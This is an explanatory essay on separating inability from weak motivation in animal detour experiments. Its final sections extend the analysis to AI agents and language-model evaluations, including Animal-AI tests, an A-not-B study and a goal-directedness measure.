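The improvement over trials also needs careful interpretation. Lukas (2025), who handled the study's review and recommended it, asked in *What is the role of sensory perception in cognitive task performance?* whether slow birds had been more likely to drop out. If three birds take 5 seconds and a fourth takes 10, the average is 6.25 seconds. If the slow bird then drops out, the average falls to 5 seconds although no bird has become faster.

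Lukas also asked about the 483 trials, a third of the total, in which a bird scored zero for persistence because it never entered the zone next to the barrier. Some of these birds presumably went straight round the barrier, but any that stayed near the start would also have scored zero.

Some animals use a sense that the experimenter has not considered. When researchers gave four species of fish the barrier task with a shoal of companions behind a clear wall, zebrafish did far better than the other three. Lucon-Xiccato explains that the zebrafish were following the smell of the shoal, which could not pass through the wall but drifted around its end. A fish that follows the scent makes a perfect detour without having to resist swimming straight at the shoal. The other species relied on sight and headed for the wall. Smell cannot explain all the results from such tests, however. Guppies scored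 the same on a cylinder with small holes that let the smell of food through as on one without holes.

### Shapes, habitats and ways of moving

Dogs and goats find it easier to get out of a V-shaped fence than into one. To test getting out, the animal starts inside the V with food beyond the point. To test getting in, it starts outside the point with food in the corner. The path is the same in both directions, so distance cannot explain the difference.

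The pull of visible food also fails to explain why the inward detour is harder, and may even predict the opposite. With the fence used for the cats and dogs, an animal outside the point can head for the tip of one side by turning less than 30 degrees from the straight line to the food. An animal inside the V has to turn its back on the food to get out. The outward detour should therefore be harder for Kohler's hens. Kabadayi and colleagues cite the suggestion that dogs avoid confined spaces. If so, a dog that hesitates at the mouth of the V may want the food, know the way and be able to hold back, but dislike the last metre of the route.

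Canaries are the clearest case of a body that does not suit the test. In Zucca and colleagues' experiment, quails and young gulls that could not yet fly got round the barrier, but canaries did not. The canaries tried several times to fly over it, which the apparatus did not allow. Zucca and colleagues took these attempts as a sign that the canaries were motivated enough, and argued that a bird that can fly over most obstacles has little need to walk round them.

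The canaries' attempts are evidence against indifference, but their goal was a reflection, and a small bird that flies upwards in an unfamiliar box may want to get out more than it wants company. When Dewulf and colleagues gave canaries a food goal and a simple barrier scaled to their size, the birds became faster over three trials. The earlier failure therefore seems to be due to that particular box and goal rather than to a general inability of flying birds to make detours.

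A similar contrast exists among mammals. *A Comparison of Detour Behaviors in Some Marine and Freshwater Fish Species* (Potrich, Orsini and colleagues, 2024) cites a report that squirrels immediately went round a pole to reach food, while dogs could not solve the same problem. Squirrels go round trunks and branches every day to reach what they want, which dogs seldom need to do.

Potrich and colleagues looked for such an effect of habitat in fish and did not find one. They gave fish the four-compartment test used with chicks, with a group of companions as the goal. In the first experiment, three species of reef fish (16 fish of each) searched mainly in the two compartments near the companions. In a second experiment, one of these species and two freshwater species also made the detour. Potrich and colleagues conclude that reefs and weedy ponds both contain enough obstacles to favour the skill.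 Equal success could also mean that the task is too easy to reveal differences between the species.

Over several trials of the barrier task, a fish gets used to the tank and becomes less anxious to join the shoal. It then turns away from the wall more easily, which can look like learning or better control when the fish just wants the shoal less. The food in the cylinder task stays appealing if the trials are far enough apart, but the long training gives the fish more opportunity to learn a routine.

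Despite these differences, Lucon-Xiccato reports that guppies that did well on one of the two tasks tended to do well on the other, unlike the dogs and pheasants in most comparisons of this kind. Both tasks may draw on the same ability, but the correlation could also arise because some fish are calmer or learn faster than others.

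## How to tell inability from weak motivation

People who attribute a failed detour to a lack of interest assume that (1) a subject that strongly wanted the goal would take any route around the barrier that it could manage, (2) such a route existed, and (3) the subject did not take it. The conclusion follows from these premises, so anyone who doubts it has to question at least one of them.

### The three premises

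Premise 1 is false when the effort and risk of the way round outweigh the value of the goal. A hen may badly want the grain behind a fence and still refuse to walk past a dog to get it. In invented units, suppose the grain is worth 5 to the hen and the effort and risk of the walk come to 2, so the hen goes. If the dog raises the effort and risk to 8, the hen stays, although it wants the grain as much as before. Doubt can also keep the hen from going, even without the dog. If it behaves as though the way round had only a 30% chance of leading to the grain, the trip is worth 1.5 on average, which is less than 2.

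Experimenters can easily overlook an animal's discomfort or fear during a test. Dogs may dislike the narrow end of a V-shaped fence, and Kabadayi and colleagues note that animals tend to do worse when they are frightened, for example when they are alone in an unfamiliar place. Regolin and colleagues suggested that when young chicks suddenly improve over trials, the cause may be stress wearing off rather than learning. A chick that stands still on its first trial may therefore want the goal and be able to reach it.

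Premise 1 is defensible if we weaken the conclusion to the claim that the subject does not want the goal enough to take this particular route. People usually mean much more than this when they call an animal uninterested.

The evidence on animals counts most strongly against premise 2. A gap at the end of the fence shows that a route exists, but an observer who sees it can't infer that the hen was able to use it, because that ability includes being able to turn away from the grain. Monkeys with prefrontal damage, eight-week-old raven chicks and canaries in a box designed for walking birds all had an open route, and all failed for reasons that had little to do with their motivation.

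Premise 2 is least secure for the keenest subjects, because strong motivation may weaken the ability to turn away.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what the experimenter counts as a failure. In most of the trials that Langbein scored as errors, the goat took the way round a second or so late, so premise 3 is false and the argument fails. The result also depends on the time limit. Van Horik's pheasants had 240 seconds to get the worm, whereas the cats and dogs at the mesh fence had 60. An animal that would go round after two minutes would pass under the first limit but fail under the second.

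### How much one failure proves

A failure can still be evidence of weak motivation when the premises are only probably true. The invented figures below illustrate how strong that evidence is and how much its strength depends on premise 2.

In a hypothetical group of 2,000 subjects, half want the food and half don't. Those that don't want it fail 95% of the time and go round the barrier by accident the other 5%. Those that want it fail 10% of the time if they can make the detour and 95% of the time if they can't.

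Suppose first that 90% of the 1,000 subjects with the goal are able. Of these 900 able subjects, 90 fail, and so do 95 of the 100 unable ones, for a total of 185 failures. Another 950 failures come from subjects without the goal. A subject that fails therefore has a 950 in 1,135 chance of lacking the goal, or about 84%. Even in this case, about half of the failures among subjects that want the food come from the 10% that are unable.

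Now suppose that only 20% are able. Of the 1,000 subjects that want the food, 20 of the 200 able ones fail and 760 of the 800 others fail, for a total of 780. The chance that a failing subject lacks the goal is now 950 in 1,730, or about 55%. This is close to the original 50% because most subjects fail whether or not they want the food.

Pushing at the barrier for a minute is further evidence that a failing subject has the goal. If 80% of failing subjects with the goal do this, but only 5% of those without it do, then in the second case 624 of the 780 with the goal push, compared with 47 or 48 of the 950 without it. The chance that a subject that fails and pushes lacks the goal therefore drops to about 7%.

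| Chance that the subject lacks the goal | 90% are able | 20% are able |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 50% | 50% |
| After a failure | 84% | 55% |
| After a failure with a minute of pushing | 24% | 7% |

The calculation assumes that a subject either has the goal or lacks it, although motivation comes in degrees, and that able and unable subjects are equally likely to push when they fail. The result also depends on the starting figure of 50%. If earlier observations had already lowered the chance that a subject lacked the goal to 10%, a failure would raise it only to 36% when 90% of subjects are able, and to 12% when 20% are.

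The ability estimate applies only to subjects that want the food, since the others nearly always fail regardless of ability. An estimate based on mildly motivated animals may be too high for more motivated ones.

### What the controls rule out

Experimenters can collect more evidence about motivation or ability. The simplest control is to put free food beside the apparatus, like the worm the pheasants got. If an animal ignores the food, its failure at the barrier is poor evidence about its ability.

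The time an animal takes to reach the free food also helps when comparing conditions. Van Horik and colleagues found that pheasants pecked more at a transparent apparatus than at an opaque one and took longer to get the worm behind it. The birds also pecked more and took longer at the barrier than at the cylinder. In both comparisons, they took the free worm about equally fast. If they had been more afraid of one apparatus than another, they would probably have been slower to eat in front of it.

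In the illustration, knowing that a failing subject ate the free food only slightly lowers the chance that it lacks the goal. Suppose that 95% of subjects with the goal eat the free food, as do 60% of those without it. If 20% of subjects are able, that chance falls from 55% to 43%.

An opaque version of the apparatus is a stronger control because the animal has to make the detour to get the food. If 90% of motivated animals can get round an opaque barrier, an animal's success there lowers the chance that it is unmotivated from 50% to about 6%. If it then fails at the clear wall, that chance rises only to about 7%, assuming 20% of motivated animals can pass that test.

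If the animal then fails the clear version, its performance on the opaque one doesn't show whether inhibition, perception or transfer caused the failure. The comparison also depends on the animal wanting the food as much in the second test as in the first. After several rewards it may be full or tired. Another opaque trial at the end of the session would check for that.

In a third control, the animal makes the same movement with no barrier in the way. A hen could walk the curved route along a marked path, or the same distance in a straight line across open ground. If it does so for the same handful of grain, the distance is not too long and its legs are sound, which supports premise 1 and part of premise 2. But a hen that walks straight towards grain never has to move away from it, so it could succeed even if its inhibitory control were very poor. A fence can also make the same walk more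 frightening.

Varying the reward or the animal's hunger is the most direct way to study motivation. If a hen fails because it hardly cares about the grain, a longer fast or a better food should help. If it fails because the grain draws it to the wire, the same change should have no effect or make its performance worse. Testing only two levels of hunger is not enough, because performance may rise with hunger and then fall, as it did in Birch's chimpanzees. An experimenter who tested one level on each side of the peak might find no difference.

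Loyant and colleagues note that researchers often let animals eat freely before tests so that differences in hunger don't distort the scores, and that the type and quantity of the reward can also affect comparisons. An animal with a full bowl of ordinary food may still be very keen on a mealworm, so free feeding makes animals more alike in hunger but not equally fond of the reward.

When an experimenter changes the reward, an animal's response to the new one can depend on the old one. Bitterman's *The Comparative Analysis of Learning* (1975) describes rats that ran a maze with 14 choice points and made fewer errors for bran mash than for sunflower seeds. Rats switched from mash to seeds after nine trials did worse than rats that had received seeds from the beginning. Goldfish that struck a target for 40 worms kept responding just as quickly when the reward fell to four, though goldfish trained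 with four worms from the start were slower. If an experimenter tests the better reward first, rats may therefore look too indifferent to the poorer one and goldfish too keen on it. Using a separate group for each reward avoids this problem.

The last control is to train the subject and test it again with the same reward at the same level of hunger. Improvement suggests the subject lacked some ability the first time. But training can also make a subject less afraid, or teach it that the apparatus contains food, and either would make it more willing to try. A second group that repeats the test without training would show how much of the improvement comes from familiarity alone.

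Training may also change what the test measures. People rarely reach perfect scores on other tests of inhibition, such as stopping a movement already under way, even with a lot of practice. But song sparrows and parrots reached and kept perfect scores on detour tasks after repeated trials. Kabadayi and colleagues cite evidence from the brain that a detour task may stop measuring inhibition once the subject has mastered it. Success after training therefore shows that the earlier failure need not have been due to indifference, but the subject may not have become better at holding back. If the subject still fails after training, that doesn't show indifference, since the training may have been too short or of the wrong kind.

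### Varying the conditions across species

Controls are harder to use across species. Bitterman asked how anyone could make a rat and a fish equally hungry, or compare the value of a food pellet to a rat with the value of a worm to a goldfish. He saw no way to do either, so he recommended systematic variation, in which the experimenter tests each species under a range of conditions and checks whether the difference between the species persists.

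He illustrated this with experiments on persistence. Once the food stops, rats that received it on a random half of their training trials usually keep responding longer than rats that received it on every trial. African mouthbreeders, a freshwater fish, showed the opposite pattern. To test whether hunger caused the difference, researchers kept some of the fish moderately hungry and others much hungrier. At both levels, the fish that had received food on every trial persisted longer. Hunger was therefore an unlikely explanation, even though nobody had matched the hunger of the fish to that of the rats.

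The same method would work for comparing wolves with dogs, or lemurs with chimpanzees, on a detour task. If dogs went round a fence more slowly than wolves at every level of hunger and with every kind of food, weak motivation would be a poor explanation for the difference. Abramson still teaches systematic variation as a way to evaluate several possible explanations in *Research Methods in Comparative Psychology* (2023).

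No study can vary every factor that might affect performance. If a detour study varies hunger, type of food, distance to the food, length of the barrier and previous experience, with three levels of each, there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations. With ten animals in each, the study needs 2,430 animals of every species, while a typical study of inhibitory control has about a dozen animals in total. Bitterman found it tempting to test only a sample of the combinations, especially those known to matter in animals that do show the effect, but he warned that the sample might be too small.

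He also thought that failing to find an effect in one species means little unless the effect is reliable in the species that show it. Training rats far beyond the point where they have learned to choose one of two stimuli sometimes makes it easier for them to reverse the choice. But most experiments with rats don't find this effect, so its absence in two experiments with fish is very weak evidence about fish. Likewise, if a species usually succeeds on a detour test, but only under a narrow set of conditions, another species' failure under one set of conditions is weak evidence of a difference in ability.

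The psychologist Euan Macphail drew a more radical conclusion in the 1980s. In *Vertebrate Intelligence*, he argued that it had proved difficult to attribute any difference in performance to intellect rather than to "contextual variables" such as perception or motivation. *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, an editorial about his work, quotes his claim that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates". He was comparing non-human animals, and he offered this as a null hypothesis, to be held until someone produces evidence against it. On his view, a species that fails a detour test may have failed because the test conditions didn't suit it.

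Bitterman's difficulty makes Macphail's hypothesis very hard to refute. After any number of failures, a defender can suggest that a different food, a larger box or a hungrier animal would have led to success. Repeated failures under sensible variations should still lower our confidence that the ability is there, though not to zero.

A later review, *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* (2020), accepts part of Macphail's position. It finds no differences in kind among non-human vertebrates, but argues that species differ in how far experimenters must account for contextual variables. This is an important concession because, if crows need training to follow a hand before they pass the A-not-B task and apes don't, the two differ in what they bring to the task, even if both can eventually pass.

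Thomas (1987), replying to Macphail in *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, proposed a way to tell inability from weak motivation. The experimenter finds an apparatus, response and reward that suit the species, then makes the task harder without changing them. An animal that passes the easy version and fails the hard one evidently wants the reward, can perceive the apparatus and can make the response. Fatigue could still explain the failure, so the experimenter returns to the easy version to check.

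Thomas's example came from rats that had to pick the odd one out of several objects in 300 problems of five trials each. The rats never did better than chance on the first trial of a new problem, but they did on the second. The same rats, equally hungry, did both trials moments apart, so hunger, eyesight and movement could not explain the first-trial failures. Thomas concluded that they quickly learned which object was rewarded in each problem but had not grasped the idea of oddness.

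A detour test with an opaque barrier followed by a clear one may not separate inability from weak motivation, because the clear barrier also lets the animals see the food, so difficulty and motivation may rise together. Measuring how fast the animals take visible free food in both conditions could reduce this problem but would not remove it.

Thomas also pointed out that negative results are hard to publish. An editor had rejected his rat study, and he believed this was partly because it reported a failure. If other failures remain unpublished, the literature may make some abilities look more widespread than they are.

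### Pushing without wanting the food

In the illustration, a minute of pushing at the wall is strong evidence that the subject wants the food only if subjects without the goal rarely push. Many of them may push if the sight of food triggers a reach or a peck by reflex. If 40% of failing subjects without the goal push, rather than 5%, the chance that the subject in the second case lacks the goal falls only from 55% to 38%. If 80% push, the same share as among subjects with the goal, pushing is no evidence that the subject wants the food.

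There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Touching the edge of a box makes an infant's hand close on it, whatever the infant is trying to get. The pheasants pecked far more at transparent than at opaque apparatus, so seeing the worm clearly helps trigger the pecking. But these birds were probably also hungry, because they ate the worm once they reached it.

A useful test is to give the subject the food after a failed trial and see whether it eats. If a bird pecks at the clear wall for a minute and then ignores the same worm in the open, it probably pecked without wanting to eat. A better test is to feed some birds until they refuse worms and then return them to the wall. If they peck as much as hungry birds do, the pecking is useless as evidence of appetite.

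A subject that tries several places, leaves and comes back, or switches from pecking to scratching is more likely to be after the food than one that repeats the same movement at the same spot. This is a matter of degree, since a hungry hen can be very repetitive and an agitated one can move about a lot without trying to get anything in particular.

### Getting round without a plan

Success can also be misleading, because an animal may reach the end of the barrier by chance. Researchers have tried to make this less likely by giving animals several routes, only some of which lead to the goal.

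The chicks' four-compartment box is a test of this kind. Researchers had usually explained the chicks' success by saying that they keep the goal's position in mind. Simulated robots later took the same test. Their designers made them unable to store the goal's position and developed them through artificial evolution that favoured both exploring and making detours.

The robots scored 22 out of 24, about as well as the chicks. Robots choosing at random would do that well only about once in 56,000 attempts, so luck is a very unlikely explanation. According to Kabadayi and colleagues, the robots succeeded by exploring, using feedback from their sensors and the shape of the surroundings. Some researchers have proposed that jumping spiders and octopuses also find their way step by step, for instance by following walls.

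In *Detour behavior in evolving robots* (1998), Miglino, Denaro and colleagues evolved simulated robots for a detour in which the goal could drop out of sight. Robots whose control networks had memory units did better than those without. The memory units supplied a changing internal signal that kept the robot moving appropriately when its sensors detected nothing, and they didn't need to store the goal's position. So a robot may benefit from some kind of memory without having anything that resembles a map.

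What an animal does before it chooses would be better evidence of planning. Rats at a fork in a maze sometimes stop and look back and forth between the paths. Meanwhile, hippocampal cells that normally fire when the rat is in a particular place fire in a pattern that corresponds to the paths ahead. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest looking for something similar in detour tests. This behaviour mostly occurs when the problem is new, so they advise against giving each animal many trials. They also recommend controlling for landmarks and for path integration (tracking one's position from one's own movements).

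An observer who sees a hen get round the fence once, perhaps by luck, may conclude that it can do so whenever it likes, and that it stays at the wire the next day because it has lost interest. Suppose that 20% of the hens that want the grain are able to make a detour, and that able hens succeed 90% of the time. If unable hens succeed by accident only 5% of the time, one success raises the chance that a hen is able from 20% to 82%. In a test where half of all blind choices lead to the goal, as in the four-compartment box, one success raises it only to 31%.

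## When an AI agent does not find another way

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) connected to software that runs its commands and returns the results. Suppose a user asks an agent to install a package, a bundle of code that another program needs. The agent runs the usual download command, but the server has shut down for good. The agent runs the same command twenty times, gets the same error each time, reports that the installation failed, and stops. Another server has an identical copy of the package, and a command naming that server would have worked.

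An AI agent that does not find a way around a dead server is much like an animal that does not find a way around the fence in a detour test. An observer could easily conclude that the agent did not care enough about finishing the task.

### Six explanations for the same failure

The agent may not have identified the cause. A message such as "connection timed out" can also come from a server that is briefly busy, in which case trying again is sensible. Or the agent may have identified the cause but known of no other source for the package, or known of one but been unable to use it, for example because it got the command wrong.

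The agent may instead have been stuck repeating itself. A language model produces each new piece of text from the text so far, so after several identical commands, another can become the most likely continuation.

The agent may instead have treated the failure as an instruction to stop. Some organisations allow software only from servers they have approved, and an agent that fetched code from anywhere else could do harm. In that case, the agent would be right to stop and report the problem. Finally, the agent may have been able to find another way but not tried hard.

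All six explanations would produce the same record of twenty errors, so an investigator has to change something and run the agent again to find out which is right.

| Explanation | What to try | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Did not identify the cause | Replace the error with a message that the server has closed for good | The agent switches servers |
| Knew no alternative | Ask in a separate session how to get a package whose usual server has closed | No workable answer |
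| Could not carry one out | Give the agent the other server's address and ask it to install from there | The installation still fails |
| Was stuck repeating itself | Replace the twenty attempts with a one-line summary and let the agent continue | The agent switches servers |
| Took the block as an instruction to stop | State in the task that any official copy will do | The agent switches servers |
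| Did not pursue the task hard | Run all the other tests, then stress how much the task matters | The agent does well on the others, and switches only when the task seems to matter |

These tests overlap. If the agent switches after reading that any official copy will do, it may have thought other copies weren't allowed, or the sentence may have reminded it that they exist. Asking the question in a separate session helps, because an agent that can list other sources there needed no reminder. But the question reveals the cause of the problem, so a good answer doesn't prove that the agent would have thought of another source on its own.

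The twenty retries are weak evidence of determination, because each retry takes the agent almost no effort and an agent caught in a loop would produce the same record.

### Animal detour tests for software

Some researchers have given software agents the same kinds of tests that psychologists give to animals. Animal-AI is a simulated three-dimensional arena in which the agent is a small ball that can move and turn. Green balls serve as food, and the obstacles are ramps, tunnels and walls, some of them transparent. In 2019, its developers ran a competition in which more than 60 entrants submitted agents to solve tasks the entrants had not seen.

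The competition included 36 detour tasks, and the agents did badly on them. *Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments* (Lehuger and Crosby, 2021) reports that the best entry solved 12 tasks and the top ten averaged about four (12%).

Lehuger and Crosby trained new agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and those that lead to reward become more frequent. In Animal-AI, an agent receives the reward for the food only when it touches the food, so an agent that never gets round a wall never receives the reward it would learn from. The difficulty is greatest in an X-shaped maze, with the food and the agent in different quadrants. Longer arms make the agent travel further away from the food.

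Lehuger and Crosby made two changes. They first trained the agents on 40 easy arenas, where they learned to approach food, slow down to turn and avoid walls, and then on 18 mazes of increasing difficulty. They also added a curiosity reward, for which a second program predicted what the agent would see after its next move and the agent received extra reward in proportion to the prediction's error. Unfamiliar places are hard to predict, so this reward drew the agent towards them. With both changes, the agents solved detour tasks that no earlier agent had solved.

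The reward for food stayed the same throughout, so a weak food reward doesn't explain the earlier failures. The agents had lacked practice and a reason to explore. In the easy arenas, where the agent could mostly head for the food, even a small reward for curiosity made training less effective. The curiosity reward is also an incentive, so the experiment doesn't show that the earlier failures came only from inability.

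*Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022) compared the competition's agents with 59 children aged 6 to 10, who played 40 of the tasks. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2025) reports that the children did significantly better than even the best agents. That paper also describes later agents that were trained on a graded series of tasks and tested on all 900 tasks in the collection. It compares them with an agent that acts at random, which shows how often luck alone is enough to succeed.

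Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues (2024), in *A little less conversation, a little more action, please*, tested the language models Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro in the arena. Each model received a picture of the scene and replied with short commands to move a number of steps or turn a number of degrees. The instructions warned the models about transparent walls, which isn't possible with hens. Each model attempted the same 40 tasks as the children three times. There were four tasks from each of ten levels of roughly increasing difficulty, so each model had 12 trials per level.

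The models solved some tasks on the first two levels, which involve reaching food and choosing between rewards, but few on later levels. The third level, which covers walls, ramps and tunnels, is closest to a detour test. The models did about as well on it as the competition's agents, but both groups succeeded so rarely that we can learn little from the comparison. The children did much better than the models overall.

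In a second experiment, Mecattaf and colleagues showed the models a worked example of a simple level. GPT-4o then improved on the third level, to about the lower end of the children's typical range. Claude did not change, and Gemini got worse. These differences are not very reliable, because with 12 trials per level, one extra success raises the score by 8 percentage points.

The failures are weak evidence of a lack of effort. A model saw one picture after each set of commands, so if it turned 180 degrees, it could miss food at its side. The models often lined up almost correctly with the food, went past it and had to turn back. They also had to finish within 30 sets of commands, while the children could adjust their movement at every moment. Like the canaries tested in a box designed for walking birds, the models had to move in a clumsy way. Developers have since replaced these models with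 much stronger ones, so the scores describe only the models of 2024.

### Repeating an answer that used to work

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning May Not Elicit Trustworthy Reasoning*, adapted the A-not-B task for language models. They gave a model several two-choice questions with answers, followed by a new two-choice question. In the ordinary version, the correct answers to the examples varied. In the A-not-B version, the correct answer to every example was A, and the correct answer to the new question was B. The repeated A answers correspond to the trials in which an infant keeps finding a toy under the same cup.

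The experiments used two models from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 family. The table shows the accuracy of the two Llama models after 25 examples.

| Questions | Model | Ordinary version | A-not-B version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Llama 3, small (8 billion parameters) | 36% | 6% |
| Mathematics | Llama 3, large (70 billion parameters) | 28% | 24% |
| Common sense | Llama 3, small | 92% | 62% |
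| Common sense | Llama 3, large | 92% | 90% |
| Science | Llama 3, small | 96% | 90% |
| Science | Llama 3, large | 100% | 100% |

Han and colleagues report the largest drop as 83.3%, which is the fall from 36% to 6% as a share of 36%. Across all tasks, the large models lost an average of 8.7% of their accuracy after 25 examples, and the small ones lost 20.8%. More examples generally made the error more common.

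One model, the smaller Qwen, became more accurate on mathematics when every example had the answer A. Han and colleagues suspected that it had a built-in bias between the letters A and B, so they tried other pairs. With C and D or E and F, its accuracy fell, as it had for most of the other models.

The researchers interpret these errors as weak inhibitory control, like that of infants. The mathematics results do not support this very well. Guessing between two options would score 50% on average, and both Llama models scored below that even before the pattern was introduced, so they can hardly have known the right answers and failed to hold back the wrong ones. The small model's fall from 92% to 62% on common-sense questions is much better evidence, because it could answer nearly all of them in the ordinary version.

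Even there, choosing A can be reasonable for a model that is unsure. After 25 questions with the answer A, a person might also expect another A, just as a crow that ignores the experimenter's hand has good reason to look where the food has always been. Han and colleagues suggest that models rely on the pattern when they are unsure how to solve a problem, which would explain why the drop was greatest in mathematics. They also tested four mathematics students in two groups, but that is too few to show much about human performance.

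Asking the small Llama model to explain its reasoning helped only a little. In the A-not-B version of the mathematics questions, it scored 18% after 25 examples when it had to explain itself, and 6% when it did not. With no examples, it scored 48%. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain the basic result, since the models answered the same kind of question in both versions.

Twenty identical download commands could affect an agent in the same way as twenty questions with the answer A, but this is a conjecture, because Han and colleagues tested answers to questions rather than commands. An experimenter could check it by showing the agent records with 3, 10 or 20 failed attempts and counting how often it then tries something else. The agent should switch less often after 20 failures than after 3 if repetition makes it keep repeating the command, and more often if it learns from the failures.

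The larger models resisted the pattern better, so newer ones may be less prone to this error. An older Llama model with 70 billion parameters did worse than a newer one with 8 billion, which suggests that better training data also helps.

### Measuring how far a model uses its abilities

None of these tests separates a model's ability from how hard it pursues the task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that does. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and capabilities it has to achieve a given goal. The formula is:

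goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) ÷ (full-use performance − random performance)

Random performance is the average score of an agent that picks its actions at random. Full-use performance is the average score the model would get if it used all its relevant abilities. A result of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, 0 means it did no better than chance, and a negative result means it did worse than chance. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

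Suppose random actions score 12 on a task, and a model that could score 18 scores 15. Its goal-directedness is (15 − 12) ÷ (18 − 12), or 0.5. A weaker model that could score only 14 does score 14, so its goal-directedness is (14 − 12) ÷ (14 − 12), or 1. The weaker model scores lower but makes fuller use of its ability.

The difficult part is finding out how well a model would do if it used all its abilities. Everitt and colleagues break a task into subtasks, test the model on each one separately, and calculate from the results how well it should do on the whole task. They do this with simulated wooden blocks, which the model measures, picks up and stacks by typing commands.

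In the first task, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. If the blocks are 8 cm and 9 cm tall, measuring each once will put them in the wrong order about 20% of the time. Averaging four measurements of each reduces this to about 5%. A model trying to build the tallest tower therefore has good reason to measure more than once.

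In the subtask, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers record its errors and use them in a simulation. In each run, they take a set of blocks, add one of the recorded errors to each block's height, choose the two blocks that now seem tallest, and note the true height of the tower these would make. The average tower height over 10,000 runs is the full-use performance. The random performance is the average height of a tower built from two randomly chosen blocks.

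The other three tasks follow the same method.

| Task | What the model does | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measures blocks and builds the tallest tower of two | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divides blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing arrangements, working out their heights, picking the best |
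| Plan and execute | Solves the same problem and builds the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Does the same, but has to measure the blocks first | All five |

The plan-and-execute task also tests how well a model recovers when a step goes wrong. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and each status message has a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

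### What Everitt and colleagues found

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Each model did every task and subtask 30 times with three, four and five blocks.

Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Even they seemed to fall a little short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests the measure captures something fairly stable about each model.

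The measurements were the clearest sign of unused ability. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but then used the numbers it had and built a poor pair of towers. This resembles the gap between knowing and acting in infants and hens, although the model had no visible toy or grain to cause it.

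Models' performance often differed considerably from their goal-directedness. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high on goal-directedness because they built the towers as well in the larger task as they did separately. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement on its own but did no better than the others in the larger task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

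The amount of text models have to keep track of does not explain most of their shortfall on the full task, at least for the Gemini models. Everitt and colleagues had these models do the subtasks one after another in a single session, with at least as much text as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, though Gemini 1.5 Flash did worse with long texts in some conditions.

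The researchers also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" or, in another condition, that its answer didn't matter. Encouragement improved its performance on the information-gathering task and discouragement made it worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model performed far below what its abilities allowed. Either lack of effort is not the main cause of the shortfall, or one sentence is too weak to change how much effort a model makes.

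### Falling towers and repetition

Everitt and colleagues checked their measure of goal-directedness against a test of persistence. A model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower falls when it reaches a certain height. The model then gets a message that strong winds caused the fall and that it can stop or start over. In one run, a version of GPT-4 lost its tower at five blocks, concluded that the wind made the task impractical, and stopped. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again, and stacked all 15. Among the models other than Gemini, those that scored higher on goal-directedness also did better on this test.

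Stopping after a fall is not clearly a sign of weak pursuit. The message gives the model permission to stop, and a model that expects the wind to knock the tower down again has little reason to rebuild it. The test also rewards repeating the same action, whereas the package agent needed to try something else when the server was dead, so an agent that tried the same address twenty times might do very well on the falling tower.

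Repetition can also distort counts of attempts. The number of measurements a model takes before it settles on a block's height could be a sign of persistence, since each extra measurement adds less information than the one before. But Everitt and colleagues found that the weaker models sometimes got stuck measuring the same block over and over. If five runs have 3, 4, 4, 5 and 100 measurements, the average is about 23, although four of the runs have 5 or fewer. The team therefore reported the median, which is 4 in this example.

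They also left out runs in which a model did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. This happened occasionally with the smaller models and rarely with the others. As with the pheasants that never reached the worm, the rule removes some of the failures that an observer would most like to explain, so an agent caught in a loop might not appear in the results.

### What the measure assumes

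The most important assumption is that a model needs less motivation for a small subtask than for the whole task. The method treats subtask performance as the model's full ability, so it underestimates that ability if the model holds back effort there. In the example with a full-use score of 18, suppose that the model works half-heartedly on the subtasks and the researchers therefore estimate 16. Its goal-directedness rises to (15 − 12) ÷ (16 − 12), or 0.75, although it tried no harder on the full task. A model that measured every block exactly once in both the subtask and the full task would score about 1 on information gathering, even if it could easily have done better.

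Everitt and colleagues find the assumption intuitively plausible and think their results support it. They argue that if it were false, the models would either seem fully goal-directed or do worse only because the text was longer, and neither was the case. This is good evidence that the models made less effort in the larger tasks, but it does not show that they made a full effort in the smaller ones, so the scores may still be too high.

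The method also assumes that a model can see how the subtasks fit together, which pushes the error in the other direction. A model that can measure and stack blocks but doesn't realise that it should measure first will score low because it plans badly, even if it is trying hard. The researchers read the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though all of them needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best.

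Everitt and colleagues also assume that their results will hold outside the block world, where tasks are harder to divide up. The stable ranking of the models is some evidence for this, but all the tasks involved the same blocks. The researchers would ideally test hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

Finally, the measure covers only the goal the user has given. Developers may also train a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, and either aim could lead it to stop measuring early. Everitt and colleagues compare this to how people and animals weigh any goal against others, such as saving energy. A low score can therefore come from a model that is pursuing another goal, and it need not be a fault. The researchers point out that many ethical principles limit the means a person may use to reach a goal. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud.

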